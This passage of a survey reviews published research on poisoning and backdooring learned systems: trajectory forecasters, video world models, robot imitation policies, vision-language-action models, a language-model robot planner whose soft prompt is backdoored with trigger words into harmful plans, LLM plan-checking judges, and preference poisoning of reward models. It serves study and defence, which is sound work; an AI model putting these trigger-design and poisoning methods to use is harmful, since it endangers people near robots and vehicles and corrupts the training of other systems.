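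In 2025 Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues published an extended version, *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models With Backdoors*. The attack also worked on a second dataset, Argoverse 2, and a second model, Wayformer, again with 5% of the data poisoned. The paper also adds a defence that works while the car is driving. It measures how strongly each nearby road user influences the forecast for the target and ignores any whose influence is abnormally high. The researchers report that this neutralised the triggers without making normal forecasts less accurate. But a real hazard, such as a car cutting in sharply, should also strongly influence the forecast, so this kind of defence needs testing in rare, dangerous situations as well as on average.

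### Poisoned scenes that look like normal traffic

In June 2023, six months before the first paper by Messaoud and colleagues, *IMPOSITION* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) described a more elaborate attack on forecasting. The researchers added cars to recorded scenes so that several ordinary-looking movements together formed the trigger. The movements had to be physically possible, safe for the attackers and unlikely to occur together by chance.

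In the simple version, the researchers chose the added cars' movements by hand, for example by making them imitate the self-driving car. In the advanced version, an algorithm used a substitute model to adjust the added cars' paths so that the resulting scenes would push a model trained on them towards the false forecast. It limited the paths to what a real car can do.

They tested two forecasting models on nuScenes, again with a poisoning rate of 5%. An attack counted as successful if the error grew by more than 1 metre. A forecast in normal traffic counted as correct if its error grew by less than half a metre. These are the results for final displacement error:

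| Version | Attack success rate | Normal forecasts still correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Movements chosen by hand | 64–67% | 73–77% |
| Optimised, same type of model as the victim's | 81–89% | 90–92% |
| Optimised, different type of model | 78–82% | 90–91% |

The attacker does not need to know which model the developer will train. However, in the supplement to the revised conference paper *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2024), Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report that the attack worked better on two other models when the attacker's substitute model was of the same type as the victim's.

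These success rates are hard to compare with the results of Messaoud and colleagues. A shift of 1 metre is small compared with the clean models' final errors, which averaged more than 4 metres. The measure also counts a shift in any direction, so it does not show how often the attacker got the chosen forecast. The algorithm designed the movements to mislead a substitute model, so they might mislead an unpoisoned model too. The 2023 paper does not give a success rate for these movements on an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from poisoning.

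The optimised attack may be harder to find in the data. In the paper's main equations, the developer trains on the target's true future, and only the added cars are false. If that is right, searching the recorded futures for strange turns or braking would not reveal the attack. But one passage pairs the poisoned scenes with false futures instead, so this is uncertain.

Two other defences achieved little. Activation clustering, which had also failed against the traffic-jam policy, lowered the attack's success rate from 89.5% to 87.4%. DP-SGD, which had failed against the driving-log attack, lowered it to 85.2%, while the share of normal forecasts that were correct fell from 92.5% to 83.4%.

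### The delivery rider who disappears

Some newer systems forecast the future as video. A video world model takes the last few camera frames and generates the frames that should follow. The planner can work directly from the model's internal representation of the future, so it doesn't need the generated video.

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a system in which a video model, VaViM, supplies a planner, VaVAM. Each training example consisted of four frames from a car's front camera and the four that followed. In the poisoned examples, the researchers edited an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames and left the last four, which showed no rider, unchanged. The video model learned that a delivery rider who is visible now will be absent from the next frames.

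They varied the rider's size and position to suggest movement, and matched the lighting to sun, rain or darkness. The later frames are genuine footage, so anyone who checked them alone would find nothing wrong. But where the two halves meet, a clearly visible person vanishes from one frame to the next. Software that tracks objects through a clip could look for this.

Shuai and colleagues trained the planner on recordings of human driving that the attacker had not tampered with, using the poisoned video model as a fixed component. They then tested the system on scenes where the rider was visible in all four recent frames and the car should yield.

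| Share of test scenes | Clean model | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rider is missing from all four forecast frames | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| The planner drives on | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| Both happen in the same scene | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

When the 5% model's forecast left out the rider, the planner drove on about 93% of the time. This supports the researchers' explanation that the false forecast caused the unsafe plan. The clean system was also unsafe, driving on in more than one scene in six.

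Standard checks would not have raised suspicion, because the poisoned model scored slightly better than the clean one on both the quality of its video and the accuracy of its planned paths in normal driving.

The backdoor also responded to things the attacker had not chosen. A rider in blue led to both a false forecast and an unsafe plan in 24.6% of cases, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4%. The paper gives no clean-model rates for these two, but the clean model's rate for the yellow rider was 12.5%. More cyclists would be at risk than the attacker intended, though developers would also have more chances to find the fault in test drives.

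Real delivery riders could set off this trigger without meaning to during a normal working day, so the attacker cannot control when it happens or who gets hurt.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The paper lists 28 attack scenes for validating the 5% model, but none of that model's three main rates is possible with 28 scenes. Most of the rates in the table would fit 80 scenes, which would give the 86.2% figure a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The poisoning rate may also be slightly understated. Each pass through the data included 1,707 poisoned examples, which is 5% of the training and validation examples together but about 6% of the 28,130 training examples alone. Neither problem could explain a rise from 12.5% to 86.2%.

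The planner failed the test for driving on if its path continued forward by at least 1.0, presumably in metres, in a scene where the car should have yielded. This is strict, because even a car that braked hard from 18 km/h at 5 m/s² would travel 2.5 metres before stopping, and so would fail. The 86.2% figure is therefore not a collision rate, but the poisoning clearly changed the plans, since the clean system usually passed the same test.

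All the riders in the poisoned clips were edited images. The researchers used one trigger, one camera view and one driving system, and they do not claim the result extends to cars with several types of sensor. A car with radar, for example, might still detect the rider and brake, whatever the video model forecast.

A poisoned video model could also affect other systems, because developers use such models to generate artificial training data. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, warns that one poisoned generator could contaminate many policies that never encountered the original attack. If developers also used the generated videos as safety tests, the tests might leave out the hazard that the poisoned model had learned to erase.

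### From a wrong forecast to a crash

None of these attacks has been shown to cause a collision. A crash rate requires a closed-loop test.

| Study | Poisoned the training data | Measured forecasts | Measured planning | Closed loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messaoud and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Shuai and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |
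| Bouzidi and colleagues | no | yes | yes | yes, simulated |

Bouzidi and colleagues show why the distinction matters. They connected several forecasting models to two planners and ran 50 simulated 15-second scenes, chosen because the car had to interact with others at junctions, crossings and merges. The table gives the share of scenes with a collision.

| Forecast | Simple planner | Contingency planner |
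| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect (the recorded future) | 12% | 2% |
| Autobot | 14% | 8% |
| Basic physics, ignoring the road and other traffic | 18% | 4% |

Each 2% represents one scene, so small differences mean little. The simple planner crashed in six scenes with perfect forecasts and in seven with Autobot's. Changing the planner made more difference than changing the forecast. With the contingency planner, driving quality stayed about the same until the average forecast error exceeded 1.3 metres.

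The 6.7-metre error and the 1.3-metre figure use different measures, so exceeding 1.3 metres does not by itself make the error dangerous. For the contingency planner, Bouzidi and colleagues scored the best of six forecasts, whereas the 6.7 metres comes from a single forecast. Even the clean model's error was 3.5 metres on a single forecast.

A planner that tolerates ordinary forecasting mistakes may not tolerate poisoned forecasts. Ordinary mistakes vary from moment to moment, but a backdoor produces the same mistake whenever the trigger appears, and the attacker can choose a bad moment. The danger also depends on what the forecast gets wrong. If it falsely shows the car ahead braking, the self-driving car may slow down unnecessarily, and the main danger is a rear-end collision. If it falsely shows a rider disappearing or a car turning out of the way, the self-driving car may hit that rider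 or car.

Constant replanning gives some protection. Autobot's input covers only the last two seconds of movement, so the braking trigger soon drops out of it and the forecast can recover. If the false forecast lasted half a second and made the car brake at 5 m/s², the car would lose 9 km/h. That is harmless on an empty road, but might not be with a lorry close behind. The delivery rider is a harder case, because a rider who stays in view could keep triggering the false forecast until the car is too close to stop.

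Different training may make forecasts more useful to a planner. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that a model trained in a closed-loop simulation, where other road users react, had up to 27.0% fewer collisions on nuScenes and 79.5% fewer in denser traffic than a model trained only on recordings. The study did not use poisoned data, so it is unknown whether such training would weaken a backdoor.

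The missing experiment looks feasible, because the simulator that Bouzidi and colleagues built already runs Autobot, the model that Messaoud and colleagues poisoned. Researchers could run the same scenes with a clean and a poisoned version, with and without the trigger, and count the collisions. They would need to make the surrounding cars react, since in the existing tests those cars repeat their recorded movements and cannot brake to avoid a crash.

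## Robots that learn from human demonstrations and ratings

Many robots that learn from people use a policy that turns a camera image directly into a movement, so a false example in the training data can make the robot move wrongly. In a self-driving car, a planner uses the traffic forecast to choose the car's movement, and a good planner may choose a safe one even if the forecast is false.

### Copying a demonstrator

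In behaviour cloning, a person steers the robot through a job while a computer records pairs. Each pair contains an observation *o*, such as a camera image, and the action *a* that the person took at that moment. Training then adjusts the policy's numbers, *θ*, to minimise the loss

*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *π*_θ(*a*ᵢ | *o*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of pairs and *π*_θ(*a*ᵢ | *o*ᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to the person's action when it receives the same observation. If the policy gave that action a probability of 90%, the pair adds 0.11 to the sum. If it gave only 10%, the pair adds 2.30. For continuous movements, such as a change in a joint's angle, developers often use the gap between the predicted movement and the recorded one instead.

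The training loss has no term for whether the robot finished the job or hurt anyone. A recording of someone dropping a glass counts as much as one of someone setting it down, so the policy learns from an attacker's demonstrations the same way it learns from genuine ones.

A cloned policy that errs in a fraction *ε* of familiar situations can make up to *T*²*ε* mistakes over *T* steps. Suppose *ε* is 1%, and that after its first error the policy never returns to a situation the demonstrator recorded, so every later action is wrong too. The chance that it has gone wrong by step *t* is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which is roughly 0.01*t* at first. The expected number of wrong actions is the sum of these chances over all the steps, so it grows roughly with *T*² at first.

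| Steps in the task | Wrong actions if each error is separate | Wrong actions if the robot never recovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 500 | 5 | 402 |

Real robots often recover from a small slip, so the true figure usually lies between the two.

### A nine-pixel trigger

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested an attack that leaves every recorded action unchanged. Their policy drove a simulated racing car using 96-by-96-pixel images. At each moment it could accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The demonstrations came from a program trained on the game by reinforcement learning, not from people.

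The researchers added a red 3-by-3-pixel square to the corner of some images in which the demonstrator accelerated. Security researchers call this a clean-label attack because anyone checking the actions against the scenes would find them correct. The square appeared only when the demonstrator accelerated, so the policy learned to accelerate whenever the square was present.

A policy trained with the square on 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.3% of the dataset, accelerated in 96% of images with the square, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Its average reward on ordinary drives was 839, against 841 for the clean policy. A less conspicuous patch of random noise worked 80% of the time.

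Ordinary driving got much worse only when more than 70 to 80% of the acceleration images carried the square, and it collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues suggest that training became unstable. A simpler explanation is that at 100% the training data contained no examples of accelerating without the square, so the policy didn't learn to accelerate on a clean track.

Timing mattered more than the number of triggers. The researchers allowed 100 triggers per drive. Showing them at random moments lowered the average reward only from 833 to 795, since accelerating on a straight road does little harm. When they showed the square only at moments when the policy gave some other action a probability close to 1, for example in a sharp bend, the average reward fell to −4,732. Results varied enormously between drives, so that average is a poor guide to a typical drive, but the same timing also lowered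 the reward with the noise patch, from 858 to 577.

The experiments did not use a real robot. The attacker needs to edit the dataset's images, and later to read the policy's action probabilities and insert the square into the live video. Someone with that much access could also feed the car entirely false images without poisoning the data, but the backdoor makes the attack easier because it requires changing only nine of 9,216 pixels. Kalra and colleagues suggest that a physical object could replace the inserted square, but they did not test one. The attacker chooses the action and when to trigger it, and the policy's own errors then compound and cause further damage.

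### A dropped part on a factory arm

In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used physical triggers on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. The arms learned from teleoperated demonstrations to sort screws by colour and to put workshop items in the right trays.

The researchers altered five recordings, a poisoning rate of 10%. In each, they placed an ordinary workshop object away from the task and changed only one part of the arm's movement. They then trained the policy in the normal way. In the examples they picture, the arm controlled by the poisoned policy drops a screw or a roll of solder wire while lifting it.

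| Arm and task | Job completed, no trigger | Attack succeeded, trigger present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FANUC, sorting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, boxing | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm, sorting | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm, boxing | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The attack clearly worked, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of its success rate, since 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. Zhang and colleagues also say that poisoning did not harm normal performance, but they report no results for an unpoisoned policy, so the FANUC arm's two sorting failures could be ordinary errors or a side effect of the poisoning.

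This attacker needs much less access than the one in the racing study. They would only need to supply a few demonstrations and later leave an object on the workbench. The attacker also chose how the robot failed. Dropping a screw is hardly dangerous, but dropping a heavy or fragile workpiece could be, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a similar backdoor could make a robot insert a battery backwards.

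A safety filter that checks joint angles, speeds and forces would not stop the drop, because opening a gripper is a normal movement. Engineers could prevent it with a rule that the gripper may open only above a container, but they would have to write a suitable rule for each job.

### Painting over the trigger

Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence that works while the robot is running. Software first separates the objects that matter for the task from their surroundings, using clean demonstrations as a guide. It then looks for parts of the surroundings that contribute strongly to the policy's decision, as measured by the policy's attention, and removes any it finds from the image before the policy receives it.

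The alternative was fine-tuning, which meant training the poisoned policy further on clean data. The researchers tried both methods on the sorting task with the trigger present.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Job completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, 2% setting | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning, 4% setting | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning, 8% setting | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Removing the trigger from the image | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

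The last row is puzzling, because an arm that drops its screw should not complete the job. Perhaps it picked the screw up again, or the two counts come from different runs. Even so, removing the trigger worked much better than fine-tuning, after which the arm did not complete the job even when the attack failed.

Zhang and colleagues describe the slowdown as negligible, and on a desktop graphics card it was. But on a small computer of the kind a factory might attach to a robot, the arm completed 29 cycles in ten minutes instead of 32. That 9% drop could matter on a busy production line.

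The defence assumes that the trigger is outside the task area. It would miss a sticker on the screw itself, although Zhang and colleagues point out that the arm might often hide such a sticker from the camera. Editing the surroundings could also remove something the robot needs to react to, such as a person's hand reaching into the workspace. A robot with this defence should therefore have a separate sensor that stops it when someone comes close.

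### Vision-language-action models

The factory policies learned fixed jobs, but a vision-language-action model also takes an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and combines it with camera images to produce movements. Developers usually start from a model that has learned about objects and words from large collections of images and text. They train it on demonstrations from many robots, then fine-tune it on their own robot and tasks.

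These four models all depend on demonstrations but differ in how they produce a movement. OpenVLA divides each part of a movement into steps of fixed size and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. OpenVLA-OFT predicts a short sequence of continuous movements at once. π₀ starts from random numbers and gradually refines them into a movement. Its successor, π₀.₅, learned from more varied data.

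Fine-tuning is an attractive point of attack because the datasets are small. Recording 1% of a 16,000-hour collection would take one person weeks, but 1% of a 500-demonstration fine-tuning dataset is only five demonstrations.

### Five demonstrations in 500

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tried to make a robot carry out a complete task chosen by the attacker. In one set of tasks, the trigger is a cup, and the attacker wants the robot to ignore its instruction whenever the cup is in view and put the cup on a plate instead. This is harder than making the robot fail, because the robot has to approach, grasp, lift, carry and release the cup correctly.

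The researchers tested all four models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of household tasks. In each set, they used five poisoned demonstrations, about 1% of the data. Each figure below is an average over the four sets.

| Model | Normal tasks completed, clean → poisoned | Attacker's task completed | Same, best earlier attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% → 72.2% | 75.3% | 10.6% |
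| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% → 93.2% | 79.0% | 17.2% |
| π₀ | 94.2% → 91.1% | 78.3% | 17.9% |
| π₀.₅ | 96.9% → 93.2% | 80.3% | 16.6% |

The clean figures come from other groups' published tests, so the losses of 3 to 4 percentage points are approximate.

Counting only failures to follow the instruction would have made the earlier attacks look much stronger. In one set of tasks, an earlier attack on OpenVLA-OFT stopped the robot from following its instruction in 94.2% of runs, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%. When few training examples were poisoned, robots under the earlier attacks nearly always moved towards the trigger object, but many that lifted it then failed to carry it, release it or place it correctly.

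Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned π₀.₅ for a real AgileX PiPER arm, using 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. With a blue cup in view, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials, the instructed task in eight, and neither in the other 26. The attack probably didn't cause all of those 26 failures, because even without the cup the poisoned policy failed in 32 of 80 trials and a clean policy failed in 30.

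The attacker made the arm put a cup on a plate, which is harmless. The experiment shows that an attacker can redirect a real robot, but not that the robot would carry out a dangerous task as reliably, particularly one that needs force or precision.

The attacker controls more than the poisoned 1% of the training data. They have a copy of the model and use it to adjust the cup's appearance, size and position so that the policy responds strongly to it. They also run the fine-tuning, and train on the poisoned demonstrations separately so that the clean ones don't overwrite their effect. A dishonest contractor or the publisher of a ready-made model could do this, but a volunteer who uploads five bad recordings could not.

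The researchers' own tests on OpenVLA-OFT, using one set of tasks, show how much these advantages matter:

| Trigger | Training | Attacker's task completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cup | Earlier attacks, clean and poisoned data mixed | 8–15% |
| Ordinary cup | Special | 20.4% |
| Adjusted cup | Single set of updates for all data | 68.8% |
| Adjusted cup | Special | 86.4% |

The comparison with the earlier attacks is not quite fair, because the new method started from a policy that had already learned the normal tasks well. But the adjusted cup makes a large difference. A volunteer with a copy of the model could design such a cup without running the training, so the volunteer's success rate might be well above 15%. Huang and colleagues did not test that case separately.

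Repairing the model afterwards was difficult. Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations lowered the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps and to 73.4% after 5,000. Compressing the camera images left it at about 75%, and blurring them left it at about 73%. All four treatments also made the robot slightly worse at its normal tasks.

| | Kalra and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
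| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real robot | no | yes, two arms | yes, one arm |
| Access before use | the images in the dataset | the demonstrations | the demonstrations, the model and the fine-tuning |
| Access during use | the policy's outputs and the live video | the workspace | the workspace |
| Chosen behaviour | accelerate | fail at one point in the job | complete a different job |

Nobody in these studies tested whether supplying only a few bad recordings could make a real robot complete a different job. This is the case that should most worry a developer who accepts demonstrations from strangers.

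### Trigger words for a planner

Some robots use a language model to break a job into steps, such as "find apple, pick up apple, put apple on cutting board", and other software controls each movement. A backdoor in the language model can make it produce harmful steps, even if everything that carries them out works correctly.

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University built such a backdoor in *MuTRAP* (2025). They assume that the language model runs on a central server and that outsiders cannot change it. To adapt the model to a setting such as a kitchen, a developer trains a soft prompt, a short list of adjustable numbers that the robot sends with each request to steer the model towards suitable plans.

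The researchers planted the backdoor in the soft prompt by training the prompt on poisoned data. They made this data by pairing ordinary requests containing a trigger word with harmful plans, then mixing these pairs with clean examples. The language model's own weights stay the same, so comparing them with the publisher's copy would not reveal the backdoor.

The attacker either supplies the training data or runs the training, and also needs access to a copy of the model to choose trigger words that work well. Later, the attacker only has to get a trigger word into a request. One of the words was "herical", which people are unlikely to say to a kitchen robot by accident.

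With two trigger words, the attack made seven language models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, produce between 97.3% and 100% of the harmful steps. These figures count steps, so the share of plans containing every harmful step could be lower. For the three-step plan "find knife, grab knife, cut hand", a figure of 97.3% means that at least about 92% of the plans contained all three steps. Without a trigger word, the models almost never produced harmful steps.

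The backdoor did not noticeably reduce the quality of normal plans. In a household simulator, all five models tested had a slightly higher average success rate on six tasks after poisoning. Even without poisoning, however, they succeeded only 37 to 69% of the time.

The choice of trigger words affects how easily a tester could find the backdoor. When the researchers trained one model with ten arbitrarily chosen words, unrelated words also set off the harmful plan in up to 71.6% of cases. When they used the model to select the ten words, this happened in 2.5% of cases. An attacker without access to the model could still plant a backdoor, but might find it hard to hide one with many triggers.

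One model also learned two harmful plans with separate triggers, and each scored 99.1%. In one plan, the robot cuts a hand, and in the other, it puts a cat on the stove and turns the stove on.

Al Nahian and colleagues ran the first plan on a real robot arm, with a toy knife and a toy hand. The request was to serve an apple, with the trigger word added. They give no success rate, so the test shows that a robot can carry out the plan, but not how often it would. Unlike the behaviour in the three demonstration studies, this plan was both chosen and plainly dangerous.

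### A second language model as judge

In *PROTEA*, the same group (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defence in which a trusted language model checks the plan before the robot carries it out. The simplest version reads the whole plan at once. The full version removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then checks one step at a time and records how each step changes the room.

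The record matters because harm can be spread over several steps. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, move the cup to a table and later serve coffee in it. Each step may look acceptable on its own, especially if the robot does other chores in between.

To test the judges, the researchers inserted harmful behaviours from a list of 91 into 750 harmless household plans. Some harmful steps came one after another, while others were separated by five or more ordinary steps. A judge's recall is the share of harmful plans it catches, and its precision is the share of the plans it flags that are harmful.

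| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 94% | 81% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 86% | 75% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 96% | 69% | 95% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 92% | 79% | – | – |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 91% | 53% | – | – |
| Phi-4 | 90% | 51% | – | – |

Checking step by step considerably improved recall for the last three models, though the paper plots these results without giving exact figures. It made the first three worse, because they raised many more false alarms without catching more harmful plans. For example, they flagged a robot for walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels. All six models are from 2025 or earlier, and a newer judge might do better.

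False alarms would be more of a problem in a home than the table suggests, because harmful plans are rare there. If half of the test plans were harmful, the figures for Grok-3-mini imply that it stops about 7% of harmless plans when it reads the whole plan and about 43% when it checks each step. A robot with 20 jobs a day would then stop needlessly once or twice a day in the first case and eight or nine times in the second, and its owner would probably switch the judge off.

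Altaweel and colleagues did not test the judges on plans from the poisoned planner. A plan to cut someone's hand should be easy to catch, but a careful attacker would choose something less obvious. The judges most often missed harms that involved throwing away keys, wallets or phones.

The defence also needs a judge that the attacker hasn't poisoned. The planner's own language model could be that judge, because *MuTRAP* leaves the model unchanged, but it would have to run without the poisoned soft prompt and not receive the trigger word.

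### Learning from comparisons

For some tasks, people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can demonstrate it. Few people could steer a two-legged robot by hand, but most could watch two short clips and say which walk looks better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores each behaviour.

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a person who compares behaviours *x* and *y* prefers *y* with probability

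P(*y* preferred to *x*) = *e*^R(*y*) / (*e*^R(*x*) + *e*^R(*y*))

where *R* is the score. Only the difference between the scores matters. If *y* scores 2 and *x* scores 1, people should prefer *y* about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people gave are as probable as possible. The robot's policy then learns by reinforcement learning to maximise the expected score of its behaviour.

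For example, suppose 100 people compare gentle and hard braking, and 90 prefer gentle. The best-fitting difference in score is the logarithm of 90/10, or 2.2 in favour of gentle braking. An attacker who can reverse some of the answers changes it as follows:

| Answers reversed | People recorded as preferring gentle braking | Fitted difference in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 80 | 1.4 |
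| 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | −0.4 |

Reversing this preference requires changing more than 40% of the answers. But suppose another behaviour, such as swerving, appears in only five of 1,000 comparisons and loses all five. Reversing those five answers, 0.5% of the data, would make it win every time. Because the policy is trained to maximise its score, one falsely promoted behaviour could do more damage than many small errors elsewhere.

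### Reversing the answers

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tested this kind of attack on six control tasks. The attacker can reverse between 1% and 10% of people's answers but cannot change the behaviours they compare. The attacker tries either to promote the behaviour with the lowest score or to demote the one with the highest.

Three tasks used simulated robots: an arm (Reacher), a one-legged hopper (Hopper) and a two-legged walker (Walker2D). The other three were the video games Pong, Breakout and Qbert. The behaviours were short recordings of random movements, and no people rated them. For the robots, the simulator's own score determined which recording won.

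The success rate measures how often the target behaviour scores at least as high as another behaviour. A 50% success rate for promotion therefore means that the worst behaviour has risen to about the middle of the ranking.

| Task | Aim | Answers reversed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | promote | 5% | over 60% |
| Hopper | promote | 10% | about 90% |
| Hopper | demote | 1% | nearly 100% |
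| Reacher and Walker2D | promote | 10% | just over 50% |
| Video games | promote | 5% | up to nearly 50% |

The 100% attack success rate in the paper's abstract, achieved with only 0.3% of the data poisoned, is for a language model. Wu and colleagues explain that the model's dataset contained many near-identical answers, so the attacker could find plenty of comparisons that affected the target.

The control-task experiments measured only the reward model's scores. No robot was trained on the poisoned scores, so it is unknown whether the hopper would have moved differently. The language model was trained on them, and with 1% of the answers reversed it chose the attacker's response 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% before. This makes an effect on robots plausible. But a policy trained to get the highest score would not adopt a behaviour ranked in the middle, so several of the promotion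 attacks on control tasks might have had little effect.

One of the simplest attacks reverses the comparisons in which the losing behaviour most resembles the one the attacker wants to promote. In the video games, it worked about as well as attacks that use detailed calculations on a model. A dishonest rater could do something similar by eye, without knowing anything about the reward model.

Ratings are hard to check because honest people disagree. Wu and colleagues argue that even a 10% fall in the reward model's accuracy might not make a developer suspicious, since differences in taste could explain it. They tried several methods for finding false answers or limiting their effect. The best one, which adds randomness to the answers and then corrects for it, helped noticeably with Hopper and Walker2D but not with Reacher. With 10% of the answers reversed, the attacks still worked fairly well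 against every defence.

Poisoned comparisons are also a risk in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many false comparisons an attacker needs to impose a chosen policy, with and without a reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies how to do this without a reward model by reversing as few existing preferences as possible.

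### More raters for each comparison

Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the rating work over many people and collecting several ratings for each comparison. One language dataset they used had about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs from only 70 raters, so four dishonest raters could have corrupted nearly 6% of it.

A majority vote greatly reduces false answers if honest raters agree. Suppose 5% of raters are dishonest and the developer assigns raters at random. With one rater per comparison, 5% of the answers are false. With three raters, at least two must be dishonest to change the result, which happens in about 0.7% of comparisons. With five raters, the result changes in about 0.1%.

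The protection is weaker where honest people disagree. If two honest raters disagree, a dishonest third rater decides the result, and an attacker could target such cases. The calculation also assumes that the raters are separate people. Someone with several accounts could supply all three votes, so the developer would need to check who the raters are as well as how they voted.

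## Electricity demand and insulin dosing learned from users

A model that forecasts electricity demand or sets a patient's insulin doses may keep learning from its users after it is installed, so an attacker can poison its training data both before and after installation. The robots in the demonstration studies, by contrast, finished learning before anyone tested them.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes this kind of attacker by how many training rounds they can reach, how much they can alter in each round, and whether they push the data in one direction or only add noise.

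### From household meters to a power schedule

Smart meters record how much electricity each home uses, often every half hour. A forecasting model learns how consumption varies with the time of day, the day of the week and the weather, then predicts demand for the hours ahead. The grid operator uses the forecast to schedule power stations, some of which take hours to start. The operator also keeps generators in reserve that can increase their output quickly if the forecast is wrong or a power station fails.

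Suppose demand will be 1,000 megawatts, but the forecast is 5% too low. The operator schedules 950 megawatts and keeps 40 in reserve, so even with the whole reserve in use, supply is 10 megawatts short. If each home is using 1 kilowatt, that is the consumption of 10,000 homes. The operator could import electricity or pay factories to use less, but if neither were possible, some customers would lose power.

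Even a forecast that is only 3% too low uses 30 megawatts of the reserve, so if a 25-megawatt generator then fails, the grid is 15 megawatts short. A forecast that is too high can lead to excess power, which *Research on Data Poisoning Attack against Smart Grid Cyber–Physical System* warns can overload the distribution system.

### Poison that builds up over days

A model that keeps learning can drift slowly. In a simplified example, the forecaster updates its estimate every day by adding 90% of the old estimate to 10% of the newly recorded demand. True demand stays at 1,000 megawatts, but an attacker changes the records to show 950.

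| Days of false records | Forecast | Shortfall after using the 40 MW reserve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 995 MW | none |
| 7 | 974 MW | none |
| 16 | 959 MW | 1 MW |
| 30 | 952 MW | 8 MW |

The forecast never changes by more than 5 megawatts in a day, so an alarm for sudden jumps would not detect the attack. Comparing the forecasts with the power the generators supplied would reveal it, because the forecasts would be too low every day. The forecast would also recover slowly. If it had fallen to 950 megawatts, it would still be about 9 megawatts too low after 16 days of accurate records, unless the operator deleted the false records and retrained the model.

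*Online AutoML* (2026) identifies this gradual insertion as a particular risk for models that learn from a stream of data, but its experiments were on network security for connected devices, not electricity.

The attacker in the example needs a lot of access. If a million homes use 1 kilowatt each, lowering the recorded total by 5% means removing from the records all the consumption of 50,000 homes, or some of the consumption of many more. It would be easier to attack a place where the records are combined. *Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021) considers false data inserted between a home and the control centre, as well as during training.

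Weather records are another shared weak point, because one false temperature record can affect the forecast for every home in the area. *Data Poisoning: An Overlooked Threat to Power Grid Resilience* reviews earlier experiments in which researchers altered the consumption data, the temperature data or both. All three attacks damaged the forecasts, even when the system had detectors for false data.

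### One attacker in a group of homes

Consumption records can show when people are at home and which appliances they use, so many households don't want to share them. In federated learning, each home trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the model's adjustable numbers to a central server. The server averages them:

*w* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*_N) / *N*

Here *w*ᵢ stands for the numbers from home *i*, and *N* is the number of homes. An error in one home's numbers shifts the average by that error divided by *N*. But the server never receives the original records, so it can't inspect them for signs of poisoning.

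Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, using half-hourly records from 20 Australian homes. One home in each group altered its training data, either with random noise or with changes generated by a neural network to do as much damage as possible. The table shows the change in forecast error for the other homes, compared with groups of two without an attacker.

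| Attack and defence | Error in demand forecast | Error in solar forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise, groups of two | +20.1% | +41.5% |
| Designed changes, groups of two | +45.7% | +131.4% |
| Designed changes, groups of five | +1.1% | +35.4% |
| Designed changes, server gives less weight to models that do badly on trusted data | +3.7% | +2.3% |
| Designed changes, each home retrains the shared model on its own data | −11.2% | −1.9% |

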